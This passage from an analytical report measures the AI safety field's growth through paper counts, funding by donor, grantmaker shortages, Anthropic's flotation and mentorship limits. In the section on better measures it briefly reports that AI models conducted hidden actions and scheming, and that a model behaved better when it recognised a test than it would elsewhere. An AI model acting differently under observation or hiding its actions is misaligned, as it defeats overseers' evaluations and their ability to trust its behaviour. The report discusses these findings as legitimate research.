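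The LessWrong post on conference papers provides evidence of this. Its search of the full texts for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders found a link in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of 954 from 2026. The search misses some links, perhaps a tenth of affiliations, but that is far too few to change the overall result. Of the 9,634 authors Roytburg and Miller found who had written only safety papers, just 1,233 had written more than one in about six years. So the typical author of a safety paper has written only one. This supports the critic at Berkeley who thought McAleese had missed many academics, though people who write a single paper add little to a total of full-time equivalents.

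A fairer calculation would use only papers from the organisations in the headcount. Riedel and Deibel counted 50 technical papers for 2020, and Vox put the number of full-time researchers at about 50, which works out to one paper per person. No later count uses Riedel and Deibel's definition. At the three conferences, papers linked to a safety organisation or funder rose from five in 2019 to 150 in 2026, while the headcount rose from perhaps 50 to about 750. Papers per researcher would therefore have risen from 0.1 to 0.2.

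This doubling is based on five papers, and faster research is not the only possible explanation for it. A paper by university staff counts if it acknowledges a safety funder, and 120 papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest funder. MATS, a fellowship, led more of the papers than any other organisation, but McAleese's total leaves out most trainees. Researchers may also have switched from writing blog posts to publishing at conferences. We therefore can't tell whether output per researcher has risen or fallen.

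Looking at single agendas doesn't help much. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* website estimates that between two and 20 full-time equivalents work on weak-to-strong generalisation, the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones, so any figure for output per person would be uncertain by the same factor of ten.

### Why more papers need not mean more progress

Much alignment research never reaches a conference. Companies keep some of it private and publish some on their own websites, while independent researchers often prefer forum posts. Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, noted that people in the field spread their ideas across different media for speed. Anthropic's name is on only 51 of the safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, though Glass.ai counted 119 full-time safety staff at the company in 2026.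 Silva and Oduro found three papers on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) and two on AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Both are established research agendas, but a conference count would barely change if either doubled in size or disappeared.

Some topics also stop being clearly about safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model, grew out of safety research, but companies now use it and related methods to make commercial chatbots useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 preprints on these methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. An abstract often doesn't show whether the aim was a safer model or a more popular one, so a small change in the rules for what counts as safety research can add or remove hundreds of papers.

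Researchers may also have relabelled older lines of work as safety. The share of conference papers on safety, narrowly defined, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. New researchers take longer than that to train, so experienced people must have changed their topic, or at least the way they described it. The counts do not distinguish new topics from new descriptions.

AI tools also reduce the work needed to produce a paper. Silva and Oduro used a Claude model to find related work, revise text and help review their code, and they used language models to classify the papers. With such help, twenty authors may produce as many papers as thirty did before, and the paper count would rise without the field growing. Safety's share of papers is less affected, since the tools help everyone. The total number of papers at the ten conferences nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025, from 6,946 to 20,160,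 and the share on safety still rose thirteenfold. AI tools therefore explain little of the shift towards safety, but they could explain a good part of the rise in absolute numbers.

### Better measures

Another way to measure output is to count citations. ETO reports that the average safety article has 28, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Riedel and Deibel considered citations at best a measure of how much people discuss a paper. Papers on the edge of the field, such as those on self-driving cars, can be the most cited because they have a wider audience.

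Ratings of a paper's importance are less useful because people don't always agree on them. *The Guardrail*, a website that collects safety papers every day, uses a language model to rank the week's ten best by significance and novelty. The LessWrong post on conference papers was meant to include a score for each paper's relevance to existential risk, but the scores were dropped because language models did this badly and human judgements sometimes contradicted each other.

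Someone could also check how carefully researchers work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) preregisters a plan to check alignment papers for practices such as testing the worst case and stating uncertainty in a structured form. So far there is only a pilot, in which one person coded ten papers. Those papers did best at admitting their limitations.

The most relevant measures for judging the value of a delay would be how many published methods AI companies use and how much those methods reduce bad behaviour. Nobody seems to have compiled the first, and results for the second are scattered. *A genealogy of AI safety* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, in which training against scheming reduced models' hidden actions about thirtyfold without eliminating them. Such a result is better evidence of progress than a larger number of papers, but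 the improvement in ordinary use could be much smaller, because a model that notices a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The same post reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified the exchange as a test in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts and in under 1% of real conversations.

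## How fast has funding grown, and does money still limit the field?

Donors gave around $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

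The number of technical researchers has grown far more slowly than funding, by perhaps 20% to 30% a year. If money was the main limit, headcount should jump soon after funding did. It is too early to tell whether that has happened, but the large funders already report they cannot find enough people to fund.

### Estimates from 2017 to 2026

Most of the early estimates came from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a wide range for 2020, up to $50 million. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come mostly from grant records, and those for 2025 and 2026 from a summer 2026 bulletin that lists eleven funders.

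| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million | All spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | about $40 million | Donors connected with effective altruism |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Efforts to reduce risks from AI |
| 2023 | about $80 million | Open Philanthropy and two smaller funds |
| 2024 | about $111 million | Eight funders and programmes, plus small donors; work on risks from advanced AI |
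| 2025 | about $550 million | Eleven funders, including governance and other work |
| 2026 | about $1.8 billion (expected) | The same eleven funders |

From 2017 to 2024 the total grew by about 43% a year. It then rose fivefold in one year, and the funders expect it to more than triple in the next. The amounts by funder, in millions of dollars, show where the increase comes from.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
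|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 63.6 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | – | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | – | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | – | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Jaan Tallinn | 13.2 | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | – | 0 | 20 |
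| Manifund | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | – | 0 | 4 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10 | – | – |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | – | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4 | about 3 | about 3 |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by AI companies | 3 | – | – |
| AISTOF, a fund with several donors | – | about 10 | about 10 |
| Other | 1 | – | – |

A dash means the funder was left out of that year's tally, not that it gave nothing. The bulletin has only one figure each for the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF, so the table repeats each figure for both years. These figures are too small to affect the totals.

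The jump between 2024 and 2025 comes partly from a change in what was counted. The 2024 tally was meant to cover only research on severe risks from advanced AI, and it left out Longview, which gave somewhat less than $30 million that year. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient includes all public grants from two funds, which support policy work, training and advocacy as well as research. Coefficient's spending on AI has certainly grown, but probably not sixfold in a year.

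Several of the 2026 figures are guesses. For Longview, the bulletin doubled the $177 million increase in Longview's total giving over the first half of the year, which will be wrong if a few large grants fell in the spring. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The $250 million is an estimate of the part of that $1 billion meant for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

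The bulletin also counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient funds BlueDot, which passes the money on in small grants. The overlap is probably small compared with the total. The bulletin also does not separate technical research from other spending, which is a bigger problem for estimating alignment funding. If only a third of the $1.8 billion went to alignment research (an invented share), that would be $600 million, more than five times the whole 2024 tally.

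### Governments and companies

These totals include little government money. The US National Science Foundation promised $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute, though it was unclear how many years the money would cover. The government later added £8.5 million in research grants.

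Figures for university funding depend more on what counts as part of the field than on financial records. One British programme puts £117 million into doctoral training in AI, enough for at least 500 students, but "responsible and trustworthy AI" is only one of its priorities. One estimate of what universities spend on AI safety each year, from their own and public sources, ranged from $220,000 to $64 million, with a best guess of about $1 million.

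Company spending has to be inferred from staff numbers. One estimate for 2023 multiplied the likely size of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture by typical salaries, then doubled the result to cover taxes, offices, computing and other costs. The total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

The same method gives a much higher estimate for 2026. At the 2023 cost of $600,000 a person for OpenAI and Anthropic, the 373 safety workers Glass.ai found at four companies would cost about $220 million a year. McAleese's narrower count of 85 would cost about $50 million. Both estimates are probably too low for the staff they cover, because experiments on the largest models use far more computing power than a fixed allowance per person would buy. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 engineers to safety and related work, who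 would cost about $60 million a year, as much as Longview gave in 2025.

### The shortfall after FTX

A shortage of money held back parts of the field in 2022 and 2023. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund closed. Many recipients of its later grants had to return the money. Charities concerned with the long-term future had expected several hundred million dollars a year from FTX, and some had planned accordingly.

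By the following summer the smaller funds were short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for individuals and new projects, reported a funding gap of $450,000 a month. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with about $5 million for its first round, received around 600 applications. The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmakers had told him for some years that they lacked good projects, but that within a month or two they had begun to lack money instead.

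The number of applications does not show how many deserved support, but Wentworth's account fits the fund's reported gap, and the timing makes FTX a likely cause. The field had also grown, so more people were applying for funding.

At the same time, Open Philanthropy was short of staff. In September 2023 only one of its grantmakers, Ajeya Cotra, worked mainly on technical AI safety, and its teams for AI and other catastrophic risks were hiring for 16 posts. Its median AI safety grant was $257,000, compared with $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. An established organisation with a good record could therefore still hope for a large grant, but a newcomer who needed six months' living costs had fewer funders to apply to. The field's headcounts are too far apart in time to show whether this slowed its growth.

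### Money has outgrown the number of people

By 2025 grants had become large compared with the workforce. Including overheads, a nonprofit researcher on a $150,000 salary costs about $300,000 a year. At that price, $550 million would pay for about 1,800 people. McAleese counted 1,100 people for that year, including staff paid by companies and governments. The $1.8 billion expected for 2026 would pay for 6,000.

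Funders often pay several years' costs at once, and some of the money supports fellows and academics missing from McAleese's count, so half the money was not necessarily idle. But these explanations would have to account for a very large difference, and headcount is growing far too slowly to absorb a tripling of funds.

Some organisations have money for posts they cannot fill. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field had published about hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer participants than they have room for. Vacancies for operations and other general staff may attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. The review also found that senior researchers who can supervise others are the scarcest, and larger grants do not quickly produce more of them. Its evidence comes largely from anecdotes and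 from a few organisations that publish a lot.

In an older example, the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency nominally worth $665 million in 2021, although it may have sold it for much less. In 2024 its grant programmes gave roughly $5 million to AI safety. The gap is partly deliberate, since the institute also runs its own campaigns and may want the money to last for decades. Still, a gift several times larger than the field's annual budget had little visible effect on grants.

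### Too few people to give the money away

A grantmaker looks for promising projects, checks the people and the plans, and decides how much to recommend. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient, that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety. He made the estimate quickly in March 2026 and had little confidence in it. When he included programme leaders and advisers, he got 70 to 90. The staff figures in the funder bulletin add up to about 110 full-time equivalents, including 70 at Coefficient. This total is probably higher because it covers more kinds of work.

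On Hazell's narrow figure, each grantmaker was responsible for between $9 million and $18 million in 2025. If the number of grantmakers stayed the same in 2026, each would have to place between $30 million and $60 million. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new recruit would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. If Coefficient hires one person fewer, he added, that money usually stays in an account for another year.

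Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had reason to stress the shortage. 80,000 Hours reports the same complaint from other major funders, but Coefficient is its main funder, and a former Coefficient employee wrote the article. Coefficient's conduct is better evidence. It routinely hires fewer people per round than it planned, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. It also closed an open call for proposals so its staff could work on other grants.

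Coefficient could spend more without adding staff by making each grant bigger, but so far it seems to have made more grants instead. The bulletin lists 226 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each. Open Philanthropy's grants in earlier years averaged $1.7 million, so the $336 million it gave to AI safety in those years amounts to about 200 grants. Coefficient therefore made about as many grants in 2025 as in all those earlier years combined, although the categories differ a little.

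Much of grantmakers' work is now creating projects, which takes more time than judging applications. They identify a gap, outline the kind of organisation that could fill it, and persuade someone to start one. 80,000 Hours describes how Coefficient gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company. Both had other offers, and Catherine Brewer of Coefficient thinks the funder would probably not have made the grant in time with fewer staff.

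The writer Scott Alexander doubted that a lack of grantmakers could leave money unspent. In reply to Muehlhauser, he named five organisations he thought could use an extra $10 million well, including METR, Apollo Research and the MATS fellowship. The SFF hires people, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to recommend grants. They direct millions of dollars using common-sense judgements that a group is good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the SFF may be doing harm.

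Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation may still lack money:

- It may want other funders besides Coefficient, and their money is scarcer.
- It could use more money, but with less benefit per dollar than Coefficient requires.
- Its needs have grown since the last grant, and Coefficient cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for a review that nobody has time to do.

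The last two are shortages of staff. The second is a standard that Coefficient sets and could lower. A donor who trusted Coefficient's earlier judgements could also give to METR or MATS without another investigation, so the shortage depends partly on how much checking funders require. Checking is useful because other funders may have rejected a project for a reason the application doesn't mention, and because bad research can discredit a promising approach. One reader thought Coefficient's own early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight.

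Another objection is that if about 1,400 people work on AI safety, fifty grantmakers have only 28 people each, which seems manageable. But most of those people already have jobs, so the more relevant number is how many others would start useful work if someone found and paid them, which nobody has measured.

Grantmaking teams have grown quickly where funders have tried. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, while Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled. Coefficient's team has grown roughly in step with its AI budget, but Longview's money is growing much faster than its team, from $60 million to a projected $350 million. The paper's author guesses that growing the teams faster would lower quality.

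The shortage could ease sooner if the job needs less experience. Hazell had told Alexander that relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of experience, were the hardest to find. Muehlhauser partly disagreed. Some of his best recruits came straight from university and directed large sums within 18 months, but he needs experienced managers before he can hire many more. If he is right, funders could train grantmakers faster than the field can train senior researchers.

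### Where money is still short

Most of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient, which supplied 57% of the total in the 2024 tally and nearly three quarters in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to 56% in 2026 because other funders are growing. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that Coefficient avoids whole groups of projects because of constraints on its public position. Its main donors have also stopped supporting some causes. A researcher whose project falls into one of these groups may find no other funder of comparable size, however much money the field has overall.

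This probably affects advocacy more than alignment research. American charities can do only limited lobbying, and some people in the field argue that research charities have plenty of money while the separate organisations that lobby are still short of it. Funders that support individuals have not kept pace either. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4 million to AI safety in 2023 and again in 2024, and the bulletin puts the figure at around $3 million, with possible delays while the fund reorganises. BlueDot's fast grants and Lightcone Commons began in 2026 and may fill much of that gap.

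Computing power is another cost that generous funders can cover only in part. Even among nonprofits, expenses vary greatly with the type of research. Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models, has spent 3.3 times what it paid in wages, while MIRI, whose work is more theoretical, spent 1.6 times its wages. Computing probably explains some of that difference.

Philanthropy cannot match the AI companies' spending on hardware. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this is due within twelve months, and all the funding expected for AI safety in 2026 would cover less than 3% of that. Much alignment research needs only small experiments or access to a finished model. But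 a nonprofit that wanted to test how a change in training affects the most capable models would need a company's cooperation, which an ordinary grant could not replace.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Many of its staff are now rich, and some have long been interested in AI safety. Their donations could be far larger than anything the field has received so far, but most of the money has not yet reached a charity, and much of it will go to other causes.

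UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays an analysis by the technology site TechCrunch, divides the total into the following parts:

1. A Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic's shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share.
2. Employees have pledged shares worth roughly $23 billion to charities of their choice.
3. Anthropic has promised to add about $53 billion to these gifts. It gives three shares for each one from longer-serving staff and one for one from newer staff.

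The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That would be worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw the pledge and that all these sums depend on the share price.

The $156 billion figure is based on TechCrunch's share price of $95, which is already out of date. At the offer price of $83, the total is about $136 billion, and *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* in Dagens PS reported that the shares had fallen below $83 within a week.

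The money will also take time to arrive. The Tech Portal reports that most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to 365, although other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Most employees therefore cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November. Some of the money will then go into accounts that let donors recommend gifts later. KSL quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects donors from AI companies to feel more urgency.

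It is uncertain how much of this money will reach alignment research. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, and Anthropic has also considered direct payments to members of the public. The employees' gifts are more promising. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of this money will go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, but those groups also work on global health and animal welfare. According to Dagens PS, which cites the Financial Times, more than 60 current and former employees have promised at least a tenth of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes such pledges. Anthropic has 5,300 staff, so such commitments may be limited to a small group, although a few very rich donors would be enough.

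If just 5% of the employees' gifts and Anthropic's additions went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.8 billion, twice the total expected for 2026, though perhaps spread over many years. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that gifts from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could reach $37 billion to $100 billion a year for all causes. Five per cent of the lower figure is about $1.8 billion a year, roughly the total expected for 2026.

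These donations would make the field less dependent on Coefficient but more dependent on the success of AI companies. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna have moved their stake into a nonprofit. A fall in AI share prices could therefore leave several funders with less to give at the same time, possibly during a delay. Researchers who depend on Anthropic's staff for grants may also hesitate to criticise the company.

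A surge of this size would make the shortage of grantmakers worse, unless donors do some of the work themselves. A few of the new donors are alignment researchers who can judge proposals in their own subject, but most have full-time jobs and little practice in giving away millions. If Ransohoff is right, 80,000 Hours thinks the field could receive as much as $5 billion a year, which is about the same as 80,000 Hours' upper estimate of everything donors had given to AI safety by mid-2026. At Muehlhauser's rate of $30 million to $100 million per person, giving away $5 billion would take 50 to 170 grantmakers.

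## Is growth limited by a shortage of mentors?

By 2025 AI safety had plenty of applicants and more money than its organisations could spend on hiring. The usual explanation for slow hiring is a shortage of mentors, meaning senior researchers who can supervise newcomers and judge which problems are worth their time. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the MATS fellowship, told the host of the podcast *Into AI Safety* that mentorship is still the field's main bottleneck. Most of the evidence comes from two rounds of interviews that MATS held with employers and funders.

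### The interviews of 2024 and 2025

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on interviews with 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, strategists, funders and policy experts. Each interview lasted between half an hour and two hours. All the interviewees spoke anonymously, and MATS published only a summary, so readers can't see how many people held each view.

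The interviewers set out to check the often repeated claim that the field's main constraint is a shortage of research leaders. They called it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even there skill with people often mattered more than deep insight. Small organisations usually had a founder with plenty of ideas but lacked money.

The study sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Connectors link theory to experiment and start new agendas. Amplifiers know enough about research to manage the people who do it. Almost every employer wanted Iterators, and safety teams at AI companies had a long backlog of experiments for them. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators. Few employers wanted another Connector, unless an experienced one with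 a strong record asked to join.

In the discussion below the study, yams and colleagues described a typical request as 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. They thought each agenda could probably absorb over 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, less importantly, enough money.

John Teichman of MATS carried out the second round in the last quarter of 2025, interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. This time he found that a lack of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations, even those with money to hire. Employers still preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine experiments.

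The emphasis had therefore moved from managers towards senior researchers. Some of that change may be due to differences in who was asked. Teichman described his report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked.

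Both studies also leave out organisations that nobody has founded yet, since these can't be surveyed. One reader said of the first study that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants.

MATS has a stake in the answer, since it provides mentorship and ended the 2025 report with a request for donations. But it had the same stake in 2024 and still found the claim only partly right. Some support also comes from outside MATS. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied to the 2024 study by quoting an update in which the team said it expected management capacity to limit its growth. The team was struggling to find managers who had worked in research or engineering, were good with people and believed in its agenda.

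### Why the shortage persists

A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, the mentors whom alumni found less valuable were generally those with very little time or little mentoring experience.

An organisation whose senior staff have no spare time hires only people who can work with little guidance. It also fears hiring the wrong person, because a weak recruit takes up supervision it cannot spare. Teichman found that employers therefore trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they know, more than degrees, interviews and even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, which praise every student highly.

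Juniors who aren't hired don't get the practice they need to become supervisors. Training a researcher takes a long time and many drop out, as Kidd wrote in an earlier comment, and some of what they need to know can only be learned directly from other people. An organisation that trains juniors also risks losing them to a richer one. Each employer's caution about hiring juniors is reasonable, but together employers produce too few of the senior people they are all looking for.

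Some good candidates fail instead because employers cannot tell how good they are. Teichman's interviewees said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Some wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Another proposal was a standard evaluation that every mentor fills in at the end of a fellowship. This would take each mentor little time and could get capable people hired sooner, but it would not help a candidate who needs two years of guidance.

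### How many newcomers there are

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete technical fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the 1,100 full-time equivalents McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

Neither figure is very firm. The acceptance rates come from the author's research, which was still unpublished, and the review doesn't break down the number of fellows by programme. The number of fellows also can't be compared directly with a number of full-time equivalents. If every fellow worked full time for ten to twelve weeks, 2,000 to 2,500 of them would supply about 400 to 600 researcher-years.

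The numbers for MATS itself are better. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) tracks the applicants for its summer 2026 programme, who first had to pass two rounds of screening assisted by language models.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
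| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS's acceptance rate of 5.7% is about twice the 3% reported for many other programmes, but it was around 15% when Kidd wrote his comment. The rate depends as much on the number of applications as on the number of places, and the same people apply to several programmes. Someone who applied to ten fellowships, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one.

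MATS put 63 applicants on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them. If mentors ranked only applicants they would have accepted, MATS could have taken about 50% more fellows without lowering its standard. Another 615 applicants reached the mentors' review, but mentors did not rank them. Some were presumably unsuitable, and others may have needed more help than a busy mentor could give.

Fellowships add to the field only if their fellows stay in it. MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. Its 2024 survey put the figure at 78%, but only 46% of alumni answered. If everyone who didn't answer had left the field, the share would be 36%. The 78% also includes 29 percentage points for people doing independent research, who may have a secure grant or may just be between jobs for a few months. MATS was separately tracing where its alumni worked, so its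 80% may be based on better data than the survey.

A later survey, with 123 respondents, found even higher shares working at AI safety organisations, but MATS (2026) treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part. Outcomes soon after a programme were weaker. MATS reported in December 2024 that, of the scholars who stayed on for an extension that year, 61% worked full time on AI safety within five months and 17% had no job. Scholars have to pass a mid-programme assessment to get an extension, so the results for everyone else were probably worse.

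The data on other programmes comes mainly from *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, in which Clay looked at more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found that about 80% worked in AI safety. He used LinkedIn profiles that mentioned the fellowship, which he thinks cover a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to list a fellowship, so the figure may be too high. Clay judged by hand who worked in AI safety and described his results as directional. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says the share for all late-stage fellowships is probably not much above 80% and gives several reasons why it could be lower.

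The headcount suggests that each fellow contributes far less. If 2,000 fellows a year were all new to the field and 80% stayed, the field would gain 1,600 people a year. But at its recent growth rate of 20% to 30%, technical AI safety gains only 120 to 180 full-time equivalents. Several factors explain part of the gap. Over 10% of the fellows in Clay's data went on to another fellowship, so they are counted more than once. Many fellows are already researchers, whom MATS tries to speed up rather than convert. McAleese's count also leaves out most independent researchers, and the 2026 fellows finished too recently to appear in it.

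Even so, the gap is so wide that many fellows probably don't find research jobs in the field soon after they finish. If so, more fellowship places would mostly increase the number of people waiting for jobs, unless employers could also supervise more people.

### How fast could mentors multiply?

A simple model shows how supervision could limit growth. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that each mentor takes on *a* juniors a year, that a share *p* of them become mentors *T* years later, and that a share *d* of mentors leave each year. If *M*(*t*) is the number of mentors at time *t*, it changes at the rate

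d*M*/d*t* = *a* · *p* · *M*(*t* − *T*) − *d* · *M*(*t*)

The first term on the right is the number of new mentors, who began their training *T* years ago. The second is the number who leave. If mentors grow at a steady continuous rate *g*, there were e^(−*gT*) times as many of them *T* years ago as there are now. Dividing by *M*(*t*) then gives

*g* + *d* = *a* · *p* · e^(−*gT*)

If each mentor takes on one junior a year (*a* = 1), 40% of juniors become mentors (*p* = 0.4) after three years (*T* = 3), and 5% of mentors leave annually (*d* = 0.05), trial and error gives *g* ≈ 0.18, or growth of about 20% a year (e^*g* − 1). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

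| Assumption | Growth in mentors per year |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% |
| Each mentor takes on two juniors a year (*a* = 2) | 33% |
| Training takes 18 months (*T* = 1.5) | 26% |
| No mentors leave (*d* = 0) | 24% |
| One junior in ten becomes a mentor (*p* = 0.1) | 4% |
| Outside recruits add 10% to the number of mentors each year | 28% |

If the ratio of mentors to other researchers stays the same, the whole field grows at these rates. The starting case matches the lower end of the field's actual growth, but this isn't evidence for the model, because other plausible inputs give very different results. Nobody seems to have measured *p*, for example. Kidd says the best MATS alumni have become MATS mentors but doesn't give a share.

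Only the product of *a* and *p* matters, so a field can grow as fast by training many people, few of whom become mentors, as by training fewer people who are more likely to become mentors. MATS has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each cohort and is moving to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). A mentor who took part in all three would train an average of 3.6 fellows a year. Even if only one in ten of those fellows became a mentor, growth would be 18%, close to the starting case.

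For the same reason, giving each mentor twice as many juniors helps only if the juniors still learn enough to become mentors. If the extra load halves the share who do, growth stays at 20%. It would also take three years to find out. Until then, the field would have more juniors but no additional mentors, so a headcount would make the policy look successful even if it was failing.

### Ways around the shortage

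The supply of mentors for fellowships looks surprisingly good. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to be mentors for the summer programme and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. The 80% may be rough, since it would leave only 55 mentors in a programme that usually has about 100. Kidd estimated that 100 to 150 of the rejected applicants are good enough, and he passes their names to other fellowships.

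Supervising a fellow for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee for several years. Someone at an AI company can supervise a fellow alongside their job, but cannot give a junior employee at a nonprofit daily guidance. So the shortage of mentors is probably mostly at employers, after the fellowship ends, which would also explain why so many trained people have trouble finding work.

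*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* links unfilled places at some fellowships to how selective they are. That selectiveness may be partly misplaced, because even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and staff who face thousands of applications have little time for each. The review suggests letting people who narrowly miss a place at one programme skip the first round at another. But empty places don't rule out a mentor shortage, because a mentor with only an hour a week to spare may turn down anyone who needs more.

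Teichman found that some large organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but bureaucratic limits on headcount prevented it. More mentors would not have helped there. A company's leadership can lift such a limit quickly if it wants to, as Anthropic's transfers of engineers suggest.

Research managers could help each mentor train more people by taking over much of the planning, deadline tracking and support for discouraged juniors, while the mentor decides which questions are worth asking. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that such managers are particularly hard to find, even though they don't need to be great researchers. Yams and colleagues estimated that each manager allows the field to take on five to ten more Iterators. If research managers enabled every mentor to train twice as many people equally well, growth in the model would rise from 20% to 33%.

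Employers may also require too much of managers. Yams and colleagues predicted that Anthropic would relax its requirements if management capacity seriously limited the company. Google DeepMind had already done so by splitting the work between research leads and people managers. The 2024 study found that people with management skills are fairly common outside AI safety, and that organisations often hire them successfully even when they have little background in the field.

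Fellows also learn a lot from one another. In MATS's 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers had provided a significant part of the programme's value or most of it, compared with 72% for mentorship. A large cohort may therefore need less mentoring than the model assumes, though these alumni had both mentors and peers, and nobody has tested a programme with peers alone.

Hiring experienced people from other fields can shorten training. Yams and colleagues thought a good Iterator from outside might need six months or more to become useful. Connectors were nearly impossible to recruit that way, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it, in discussion with others who have done it for years. An outsider may therefore be able to supervise experiments long before they can choose a research agenda.

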